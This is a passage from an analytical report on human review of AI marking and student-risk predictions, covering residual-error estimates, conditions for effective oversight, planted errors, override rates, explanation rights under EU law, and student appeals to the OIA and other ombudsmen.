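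This small study looked at how people experienced the task and didn't report how many of the AI's errors they caught. The participants were new to the work. Someone who did it every week might learn not to re-mark everything, or might get used to approving the AI's marks without checking them.

### Teachers who liked supervising

*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports more positive results from a classroom trial in Washington State, where 21 teachers used a product called Colleague AI with more than 600 students for seven weeks. The product could draft a mark scheme, mark students' work and write comments, while the teachers controlled the final grades. They described supervising the AI "not as a burden" but as a chance to make the feedback more personal, and some rewrote its comments in their own voice.

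Teachers had much less confidence in the AI's marks. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same trial, quotes a marine biology teacher whose 10-point assignment the AI marked out of 10 for some students and out of 20 for others. After adjusting for teachers who answered more than once, the researchers reported that 42% of the 13 teachers who returned the survey on marking found the AI's feedback vague, wrong or otherwise not useful. An English teacher said her students loved the prospect of quick feedback because she usually takes two or three weeks to mark their writing.

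The trial doesn't show that review is easy to fit into a normal week. The teachers volunteered, were paid, and agreed to spend five to ten hours a week on the project. Nineteen of them used the marking tool on 936 pieces of work, about 49 each. Several of the researchers worked for the company behind the product, and the results rely largely on what teachers told them. Nobody measured how long the teachers spent on each piece of work or how many errors they missed.

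The two studies are compatible. The American teachers knew their students and could turn a mediocre comment into a useful one, so reviewing was still a kind of teaching. The German participants reviewed answers written by strangers or, in the programming exercises, by the same AI model that had marked them, and they could only confirm or correct the points. An exam board's reviewers would be in much the same position as the German participants.

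### How many errors remain

A simple formula estimates how many wrong marks are left after review:

residual errors = N × e × (1 − c × d)

N is the number of cases, and e is the share that the system gets wrong. c is the share of those errors that the system sends to a reviewer, and d is the chance that she corrects an error she sees.

Suppose software marks 10,000 scripts and gets 800 wrong. It sends 2,500 scripts to reviewers, including 400 of the ones it got wrong. The reviewers correct 60% of those 400 errors, or 240, so 560 of the 800 remain. At 4 minutes a script, the review takes about 167 hours, or 42 minutes for each error corrected.

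The table shows what happens if the board changes the arrangement. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Scripts reviewed | Errors sent (c) | Chance of correction (d) | Errors left | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2,500 | 50% | 60% | 560 | 167 |
| Better choice of scripts | 2,500 | 80% | 60% | 416 | 167 |
| 8 minutes a script instead of 4 | 2,500 | 50% | 80% | 480 | 333 |
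| Every script for 4 minutes | 10,000 | 100% | 60% | 320 | 667 |
| Every script for 15 seconds | 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 720 | 42 |
| Original, but software wrong on 4% | 2,500 | 50% | 60% | 280 | 167 |

The board could say in both the fourth and fifth arrangements that a person had reviewed every script, but the quick look leaves more than twice as many errors as the other. More careful reviewers can't fully make up for a poor choice of scripts, because the original arrangement would leave 400 errors even if they corrected every one they saw. Halving the software's error rate leaves fewer errors than any other change in the table and takes no extra review time, though improving the software may be expensive or impossible.

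The formula underestimates the number of errors because it leaves out those that reviewers introduce. In the original arrangement, reviewers see 2,100 correctly marked scripts. If they wrongly change 5% of those, they add 105 errors and the total rises from 560 to 665. The formula also assumes that each error is either fully corrected or not corrected at all, but a reviewer anchored on the AI's mark may correct only part of it. And d will probably fall if reviewers are tired, or if the software has been right so often that they have stopped expecting mistakes.

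### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- causal power, meaning that she can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a problem and what to do about it;
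- self-control, meaning that she can decide what to do and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

The researchers use university admissions to illustrate two of these. Someone who oversees a tool that assesses applications may have enough causal power, even without a button that stops the software, if she can disregard its recommendation and report problems to the supplier. A racist in the same job could override the tool whenever it ranked people of colour highly. He would have the power, knowledge and self-control, but his oversight would make the decisions worse.

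Legal tests of meaningful involvement already cover much of the first two conditions, since they concern the reviewer's authority, competence and information. Self-control is a further condition, which an institution could easily overlook. Sterz and colleagues would not count oversight as effective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, however well trained the reviewer is. Conflicting duties can also affect a reviewer's intentions. For example, an exam board that pays reviewers by the script gives them a reason to accept marks quickly.

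Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. This matters for universities that have staff approve each decision so that somebody is accountable. If an adviser had no time to find out that a student's attendance record was wrong, she lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires, and it would be unfair to put all the blame on her. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, suggests that overseers feel this themselves. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash.

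Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on the context, and they don't specify how much is enough. A university could still use the four conditions to find the weakest part of its process. For example, training would do little for an adviser who already understands the system but has forty cases to finish in one morning.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

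The AI's mark can't anchor an examiner who decides on her own mark before seeing it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to partly counter anchoring, although people then like the system less. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is sceptical about human oversight in general but counts this among the more promising ideas. The research they cite isn't about marking, but Texas already hides the program's score from its human scorers.

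The drawback is that the examiner has to do nearly all the work of marking. If that takes 10 minutes a script, reviewing 2,500 scripts would take 417 hours instead of 167. A board might therefore reserve this method for scripts near an important grade boundary.

Blind review is harder to use with predictions, because an adviser who receives a list of flagged students already knows that the system flagged them. A university could mix in some unflagged students without telling her which they were, and have her record her view of each file before she sees the score. She would have more files to read, but she might also find students the system had missed.

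### Choosing what to review

Reviewers will probably pay more attention to 50 doubtful cases than to 500 easy ones. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, an opinion piece on a University of Kent staff blog, argues that if staff have to approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations, review becomes a routine that gives everyone a false sense of safety.

Conformal prediction, a method that Sterz and colleagues describe, is one way to choose the doubtful cases. The software gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. For an essay, the set might be just "2:1", in which case the mark would stand, or "2:1 or 2:2", in which case an examiner would choose between them. On some tasks, people and software together were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. But the guarantee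 holds on average, and only if the new essays resemble those used to set the system up. An examiner should be able to give a mark outside the set, since the set might leave out the First that an essay deserved.

The board also needs a random sample of the scripts that nobody would otherwise review. In the original example, 7,500 such scripts contain 400 errors, so a sample of 500 would contain about 27. Reviewers who saw the AI's marks would notice only 60% of those, or about 16, and the board would conclude that the 7,500 scripts contained about 240 errors. To avoid this, examiners should mark the sample without seeing the AI's marks, which would take about 83 hours at 10 minutes a script. Some of the differences between their marks and the AI's will be ordinary disagreement about essays.

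### Planted errors

The board can measure d directly by adding some deliberately wrong AI marks and counting how many the reviewers correct. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when the system is usually right. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors during their own training became better at spotting them. It is still unknown whether this would work for markers.

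Adding 125 such scripts to the 2,500 would give reviewers about 8 more hours of work, and senior examiners would also need time to agree on the right marks. The board would also have to make sure no student received a planted mark.

Planted errors need to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches an essay marked 5 out of 100 may still miss a First that the AI has marked down to 69. The results are more reliable for a whole team than for one person. If a team catches 60 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If one reviewer catches 6 of 10, her true rate could be from about 26% to 88%, so the board shouldn't dismiss her on that evidence.

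### Reasons and override rates

Requiring reviewers to give written reasons may make them more careful, and would help a university show that its reviews were real. But Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may leave a mark alone even when she suspects it is wrong. The University of Kent piece makes the same point about screens where approval takes one click and rejection needs a written justification.

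One remedy is to ask reviewers for reasons on every override and a random tenth of the acceptances. This may work better than asking for reasons on all 2,500 scripts. At one extra minute a script, that would add about 42 hours to the 167, and reviewers would probably start pasting in the same sentence. If the software picks the tenth only after the reviewer has decided, she can't save her effort for those scripts.

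Monitoring how often each reviewer overrides the system takes almost no extra work, since the software already has the data. A rate close to zero is a reason to look more closely. Green notes that some official guidance, including an earlier version of the ICO's, went further and warned that decisions might count as solely automated if staff agreed with the system too often.

One objection is that people often override algorithms for the worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently ignored a program's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than White ones with the same score. In the marking example, reviewers override 14% of the marks, but someone changing marks at random could have the same rate, so it doesn't show whether the changes are improvements. The board should therefore use the rate only to decide whose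 work to check, and never as a target. Comparing a reviewer's rates at the start and end of a shift might also show whether she gets tired.

### Protected time and the power to stop

These measures won't help much if reviewers don't have time for them. The 167 hours in the example come to about four and a half weeks of full-time work. If a university hasn't budgeted for this, its staff will do the review in whatever time they can spare. A university could set a maximum number of cases per hour, calculate the hours of review before it buys the software, and subtract them from the promised saving to see whether any is left. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists suggests why a limit matters, since bad advice led to larger errors when the experts were rushed.

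Shorter sessions might also help. Some workshop participants wanted reminders to take breaks, and others wanted the software to end the task after a set time. Participants also liked variety and wanted to discuss odd answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues think these measures keep reviewers motivated, but they haven't tested whether the measures improve accuracy.

A reviewer also needs a way to act on a problem that affects more than one student. Suppose she notices that the software has given zero to three good answers that used bullet points. She can correct those three, but there may be a hundred more that nobody will review. She should be able to have the results held back while someone searches for the others. An exam board might let any reviewer report such a problem and give a named senior examiner the power to suspend the system. The board could also arrange in advance for the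 system to stop automatically if, say, more than 10% of the marks in a random sample are wrong.

The power to suspend the system requires few resources until somebody uses it. Results may then be late, and the board needs enough trained examiners to take over. Without them, the person in charge will be under great pressure to let the marks stand and will have little practical ability to suspend the system.

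### Should institutions have to prove that review works?

Green examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He concluded that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies may also do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame from the managers who chose it to the staff who operate it. He cites Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when critics objected, called it merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. A university could similarly buy a program because it predicts better than advisers do, then defend it by saying that advisers check its predictions.

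Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any proposed human oversight. It could use the algorithm only after a public review approved the report. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of the work when a decision needs little discretion, and would have people decide without an untrustworthy one when a decision needs a lot. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that adding the algorithm helps. On this view, software could mark the answer "oxygen" by itself, but a board considering whether to withdraw a nursing student shouldn't see an unreliable prediction.

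Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. His evidence also predates today's language models and comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory experiments. Later research found that people and AI together tend to outperform either alone when the person is better than the AI, as experienced examiners may still be. But none of this gives institutions a reason to avoid collecting evidence on how well reviewers perform, since the disagreement is about what that evidence would show.

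The staff time needed is a more serious objection. Suppose an exam board tests its review process on 300 scripts. Two senior examiners mark each script and agree on the right mark, an ordinary examiner marks every script alone, and another reviews the AI's marks. If each marking takes 10 minutes and each review takes 4, the test takes about 170 hours, slightly more than the review in the original example. If the AI gets 8% wrong, the test would include only about 24 real errors, so the board would have to plant more. A large exam board could spare the staff time, but a small college probably couldn't. Colleges could share results, although Williamson warns that evidence from one assessment may not apply to another with different questions or students.

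Defenders of human review could also say that Green sets a double standard, because examiners never had to prove their accuracy before marking alone. The test described above addresses this objection by including an examiner who works without the AI. If she does worse than the AI and a reviewer together, the board has a reason to switch.

The arguments for human review based on responsibility and judgement don't depend on accuracy, but a weaker form of Green's demand for evidence still applies to them. A university that relies on these arguments should be able to show that its reviewers read the work, had time to think about it and could have decided differently. It could find out much of this from its own records, without running an experiment.

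## Appeals and explanations

Any reviewer will miss some errors, leaving students to object to them. Reviewing only the cases that students appeal takes far less work than checking every case, and the second reviewer can hear the student's account. But appeals correct only the errors that students notice and pursue.

### Who gets as far as an appeal

To challenge a decision that software got wrong, a student usually has to suspect that software played a part, find the time and sometimes the money to object, and say what went wrong. The engineering student whose lecturer forgot to record him at three lab sessions would have no reason to suspect software if the university's email didn't mention a prediction. British universities must tell students about significant decisions that are solely automated. But a lecturer who reads an essay and then accepts a chatbot's mark has probably played a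 meaningful part in the decision, so this duty wouldn't apply and her student may never find out about the chatbot.

Suppose software gives 100 students a mark that is too low. Half of them suspect an error, half of those have time to appeal, and 60% of those can point to the fault. Even a panel that decided every appeal correctly would fix only 15 marks. A reviewer who read every script beforehand and caught 60% of the errors would fix 60, though she would also have to read every script the software had marked correctly.

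The barriers to appealing seem to be high in practice. In *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA's drive for simplicity*, an article for the higher education site Wonkhe, Dickinson cites figures from the Office for Students, England's university regulator. They show that 35% of students lacked the time and energy to complain, and a quarter feared consequences for their grades or their relationships with staff. Only 8% had heard of the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales. The OIA charges students nothing, but money can matter elsewhere. In Texas, school districts pay to have a test rescored unless the score changes.

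### What an explanation has to contain

A student can't say what went wrong unless she knows roughly how the university reached its decision. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, the CJEU considered what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this finding then asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

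The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may help to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The explanation must also address the person's own case, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* points out.

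A company can't escape this duty just by claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA had done. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A university that buys marking software should therefore make sure the supplier will cooperate. British courts don't have to follow this ruling or the SCHUFA ruling.

The GDPR gives a right to an explanation only to people who are subject to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that an institution takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person was meaningfully involved. A student can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Students probably can't rely on this before 2 December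 2027, when the Act's duties for high-risk systems in education start to apply.

### Two explanations of the same mark

Suppose a student gets 58 for a history essay, two marks short of a 2:1. The university tells her that an AI system assessed it against the department's criteria, with 40 marks for argument, 30 for evidence, 20 for structure and 10 for style. This explanation is inadequate because everyone else in the class would receive the same one.

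An adequate explanation would tell the student that the software gave her 22 for argument, 15 for evidence, 13 for structure and 8 for style. It took marks off for evidence because it found no source for her figures on grain prices. With a source, she would have had 20 for evidence and 63 overall. Her lecturer read the essay and did not change the mark. She could then reply that the source is in a footnote, which the software apparently ignored and her lecturer missed.

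The CJEU's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" is difficult to meet with a language model. If the university asks a chatbot to justify a mark, it will produce fluent reasons, but these may have little to do with how it arrived at the mark. A more reliable method is to test a possible cause directly, for example by moving a source from a footnote into the main text, running the essay through the software several times and checking whether the mark rises. The university can do this without understanding how the model works internally, but it will find only the causes that somebody thinks to test.

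### Academic judgement

A student at an English university may have a full explanation of her mark and still be unable to get it changed. Under the *Review of student complaints* part of the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) cannot review any part of a complaint that concerns "matters of academic judgment".

The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines academic judgement as a judgement about a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. This normally includes marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback. The OIA cannot review academic judgement, but it can look at whether the university's procedures were fair, what the facts were, how the university considered the evidence and whether anyone was biased. Universities may apply a similar limit to their own appeals, as the University of Cambridge's *Academic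 Judgment* explains. A student therefore has a good case if the examiner skipped the last page of her work, but little chance of a hearing if she only thinks her mark should have been 65 instead of 58.

The rule is sensible, because an adjudicator who has never studied medieval history is not qualified to re-mark an essay on it. But it has limits. In *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education*, a 2013 High Court case, a student challenged the OIA's view that a finding of plagiarism was always a matter of academic judgement. Sir Stephen Sedley, the judge who allowed the case to go ahead, thought some allegations needed no such judgement, such as an allegation that a student had left out inverted commas. The OIA's current guidance is that decisions about plagiarism "normally" involve academic judgement, which must be based on evidence.

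### Whether AI marking weakens the protection

In October 2026, Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), also by Dickinson, argued that universities may lose this protection if they use AI to mark. The argument has four steps:

- The law protects a mark from challenge because it depends on an expert's opinion.
- If a lecturer merely approves an AI's mark, no expert has formed an opinion of the work.
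- Whether an expert formed an opinion is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate.
- The OIA could therefore consider a complaint about the mark.

The OIA's guidance supports the idea that the protection depends on expertise, since it excludes judgements whose only claim to be academic is that an academic made them. The OIA's draft of a new scheme makes this even clearer by describing academic judgement as a decision that only a person with the appropriate academic expertise can make. A university that lets software award marks would find it hard to argue that only an expert could have awarded them.

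The lecturer has plainly formed an opinion if she marked the essay before seeing the AI's mark, and plainly hasn't if she approved thirty marks in five minutes. Many cases will be harder to judge. Dickinson cites the Greek experiment in which teachers under-corrected harsh marks, but a lecturer who reads an essay and lowers her mark because of the AI's has still formed an opinion, though not a very independent one. A mark scheme written by experts, which a university might also cite, shows expert judgement about the assignment but not about this student's essay.

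The OIA can investigate who marked the work, but a student may struggle to prove that AI did. *AI and academic misconduct* (OIA, 2025) summarises the case of an MBA student who complained that the feedback on a dissertation was generic and partly AI-generated, and who relied on a detector's result. The university denied that anyone had used AI. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the detector, and noted that two people had marked the dissertation. The unreliability of detectors, which often helps students accused of cheating, counted against this student. The marking software's records would be better evidence, if the university keeps them and the student can obtain them.

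I find the last step the least convincing. The Act excludes complaints about *matters* of academic judgement, and what an essay deserves is arguably such a matter even if no expert has considered it. The OIA might then refuse to consider whether the essay deserved a 65 but agree to consider whether any academic had marked it. If none had, it would probably recommend that one should, and the student's mark could go up or down. Universities would lose less than Dickinson's title suggests, though the loss would still be expensive if hundreds of students complained about the same software. No court or OIA decision seems to have tested the argument.

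### What the OIA objected to in cheating cases

The OIA published six case summaries about AI in July 2025. In five of them, the university had accused the student of using AI to cheat. The OIA upheld two of these complaints and part of a third, rejected one from a student who had admitted undeclared AI use, and helped to settle the other. It presumably chose the cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often students win.

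People had reviewed the suspicion in every case, so the problem was how they reviewed it. A panel gave an autistic student zero after comparing an essay with the student's other work, but it hadn't shared all of this evidence with the student or properly considered the student's planning notes. When the OIA asked the university to reconsider, the university found no misconduct. Another university questioned an international student about coursework long after the student had submitted it. It shared none of its evidence beforehand and never asked how the student had written the work. It then dismissed the appeal, saying that "the grounds had not been met", which the OIA did not regard as meaningful consideration.

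In a third case, the university claimed that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. The OIA read the full transcript and found that the student had only mentioned using Google to look for synonyms. Staff may also need to think more carefully about evidence they can check. One university relied heavily on false references in an essay as evidence, although the student had supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. It didn't explain why it found these unconvincing, and it offered to reconsider after the OIA raised this.

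These cases are the basis for the advice in the OIA's *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*. The university has to prove its allegation, share all the relevant evidence, including detector reports, and give clear reasons. It should consider how long ago the student did the work. The OIA still receives few complaints about AI, although it received more than 4,000 complaints of all kinds in 2025, according to the OIA's *Scheme Consultation* (2026).

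Australia's National Student Ombudsman opened in February 2025 and received 1,470 complaints in its first five months, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25*. It can look at disciplinary action, but according to Ombudsman Tasmania's *The National Student Ombudsman*, it doesn't handle disputes about academic judgement, such as grades. The national ombudsman doesn't seem to have published anything specifically on AI.

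### The OIA's shorter scheme

The OIA wants to replace its 23 rules with 13 and, if its board agrees, start the new scheme in autumn 2027. Students would have six months after the university's final decision to complain, instead of the current 12. The OIA points out that complaints took just over three months on average to reach it in 2025. Dickinson replies that time limits matter most to those who take much longer than average, such as students with a long illness.

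I think his more serious objection concerns the student's right to answer the university. Under the current rules, the OIA always lets a student respond to the university's comments. Under the draft, it would only "generally" share information and give both sides equal opportunities to comment. In a dispute about AI, the university holds the software's output, the settings and the record of what the reviewer did. A student who can't respond to the university's account of these has little chance of correcting it. IHE, which represents higher education providers, also worries in its *Response to OIA Scheme consultation* (2026) that the new scheme would be less clear and predictable.

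### Appeals if AI marked public exams

School exams have a separate appeals system, and Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, doubts that it would work if AI were the main marker. In evidence to MPs in January 2026, published in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026), he called it "a principle of natural justice" that a student can ask a different human being to look at her work. He asked what would happen if that person decided the AI had marked an answer wrongly. The same AI would have marked all the other candidates, so those who hadn't asked for a review might have wrong marks too.

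The exam board could still help the student who appealed, because a senior examiner could mark her answer and ignore the AI. Deciding what to do about everyone else is harder. Suppose the examiner finds that the software gave no marks for a correct answer written in the margin. The board could look for other answers in the margin and re-mark them, so a single appeal might help thousands of students who never complained, which an appeal against a human examiner rarely does.

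But if nobody can work out why the software got the answer wrong, the board has to either leave the other marks alone or have people check them. Checking one answer on 200,000 scripts, at a minute each, would take about 3,300 hours, possibly in the few weeks before universities fill their places. Bauckham's objection is strongest in this case. A board that planned to use AI as the main marker would have to decide in advance how many similar errors would trigger a wider check, and keep enough examiners available to do it.

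### An audit of American universities

The Constitution requires American public universities to give students due process, which broadly means telling them what they are accused of and letting them answer before imposing a serious penalty. Courts can also hold both public and private universities to their own published procedures. *The Due Process Deficit*, a 2026 study by Teleki, Choi and colleagues, therefore examined what 79 universities had published about AI.

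The researchers chose a varied group of large and small universities and teaching colleges, and collected links to their AI policies in December 2025. Three paid annotators then searched each university's pages for 11 items, spending up to five minutes on each. The items included a definition of AI use, sample wording for course outlines and a student committee on AI policy. Another was a rule that a person must review misconduct decisions and that these decisions can't be based solely on AI detectors. A clear statement earned 1 point, and a partial statement earned half a point. Annotators gave 0 if they found nothing or couldn't decide in time. In the main ranking, a university's score was in effect its share of the 33 points available from the three annotators.

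The University of New Hampshire scored highest, with 27 of the 33 points (82%), and the two lowest universities got 27%. Universities generally did better at defining rules and supporting faculty than at collecting feedback or controlling the use of detectors, for which explicit procedures were rare. Strength in AI research made little difference to a university's score. The California Institute of Technology, for example, ranked 71st.

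The overall score is a poor guide to how well a university protects a student accused of cheating. Only two of the 11 items concern detectors, so a university that got nothing for either and full marks on the rest would still score 82%, the same as New Hampshire. Students would learn more from the scores for individual items.

The annotators also often disagreed. Their agreement on individual items was only 0.26, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Teleki and colleagues treat this as a sign that the policies are unclear. That is partly fair, because a student in a hurry would have the same trouble, but careless annotators would disagree too. When two doctoral students repeated the work for ten universities, their scores were only moderately correlated with the annotators' and slightly lower on average.

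The researchers also had a language model carry out the audit. Its rankings differed from the human ones by 15 to 17 places on average, and in one comparison it ranked Notre Dame 77th, while the annotators had ranked the university fifth. The researchers conclude that such audits still need human judgement. I think they are probably right, but the annotators disagreed so much that some of the gap may come from errors in the human ranking.

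The audit covered only public pages, so it may have missed rules that universities keep on internal sites. It also couldn't show whether staff follow the rules. The Australian Catholic University had told staff not to rely on a detector alone, yet the ABC found evidence that they regularly did. A student there could at least quote the rule in an appeal, whereas a student at a university without such a rule would first have to argue that a detector's score isn't enough.
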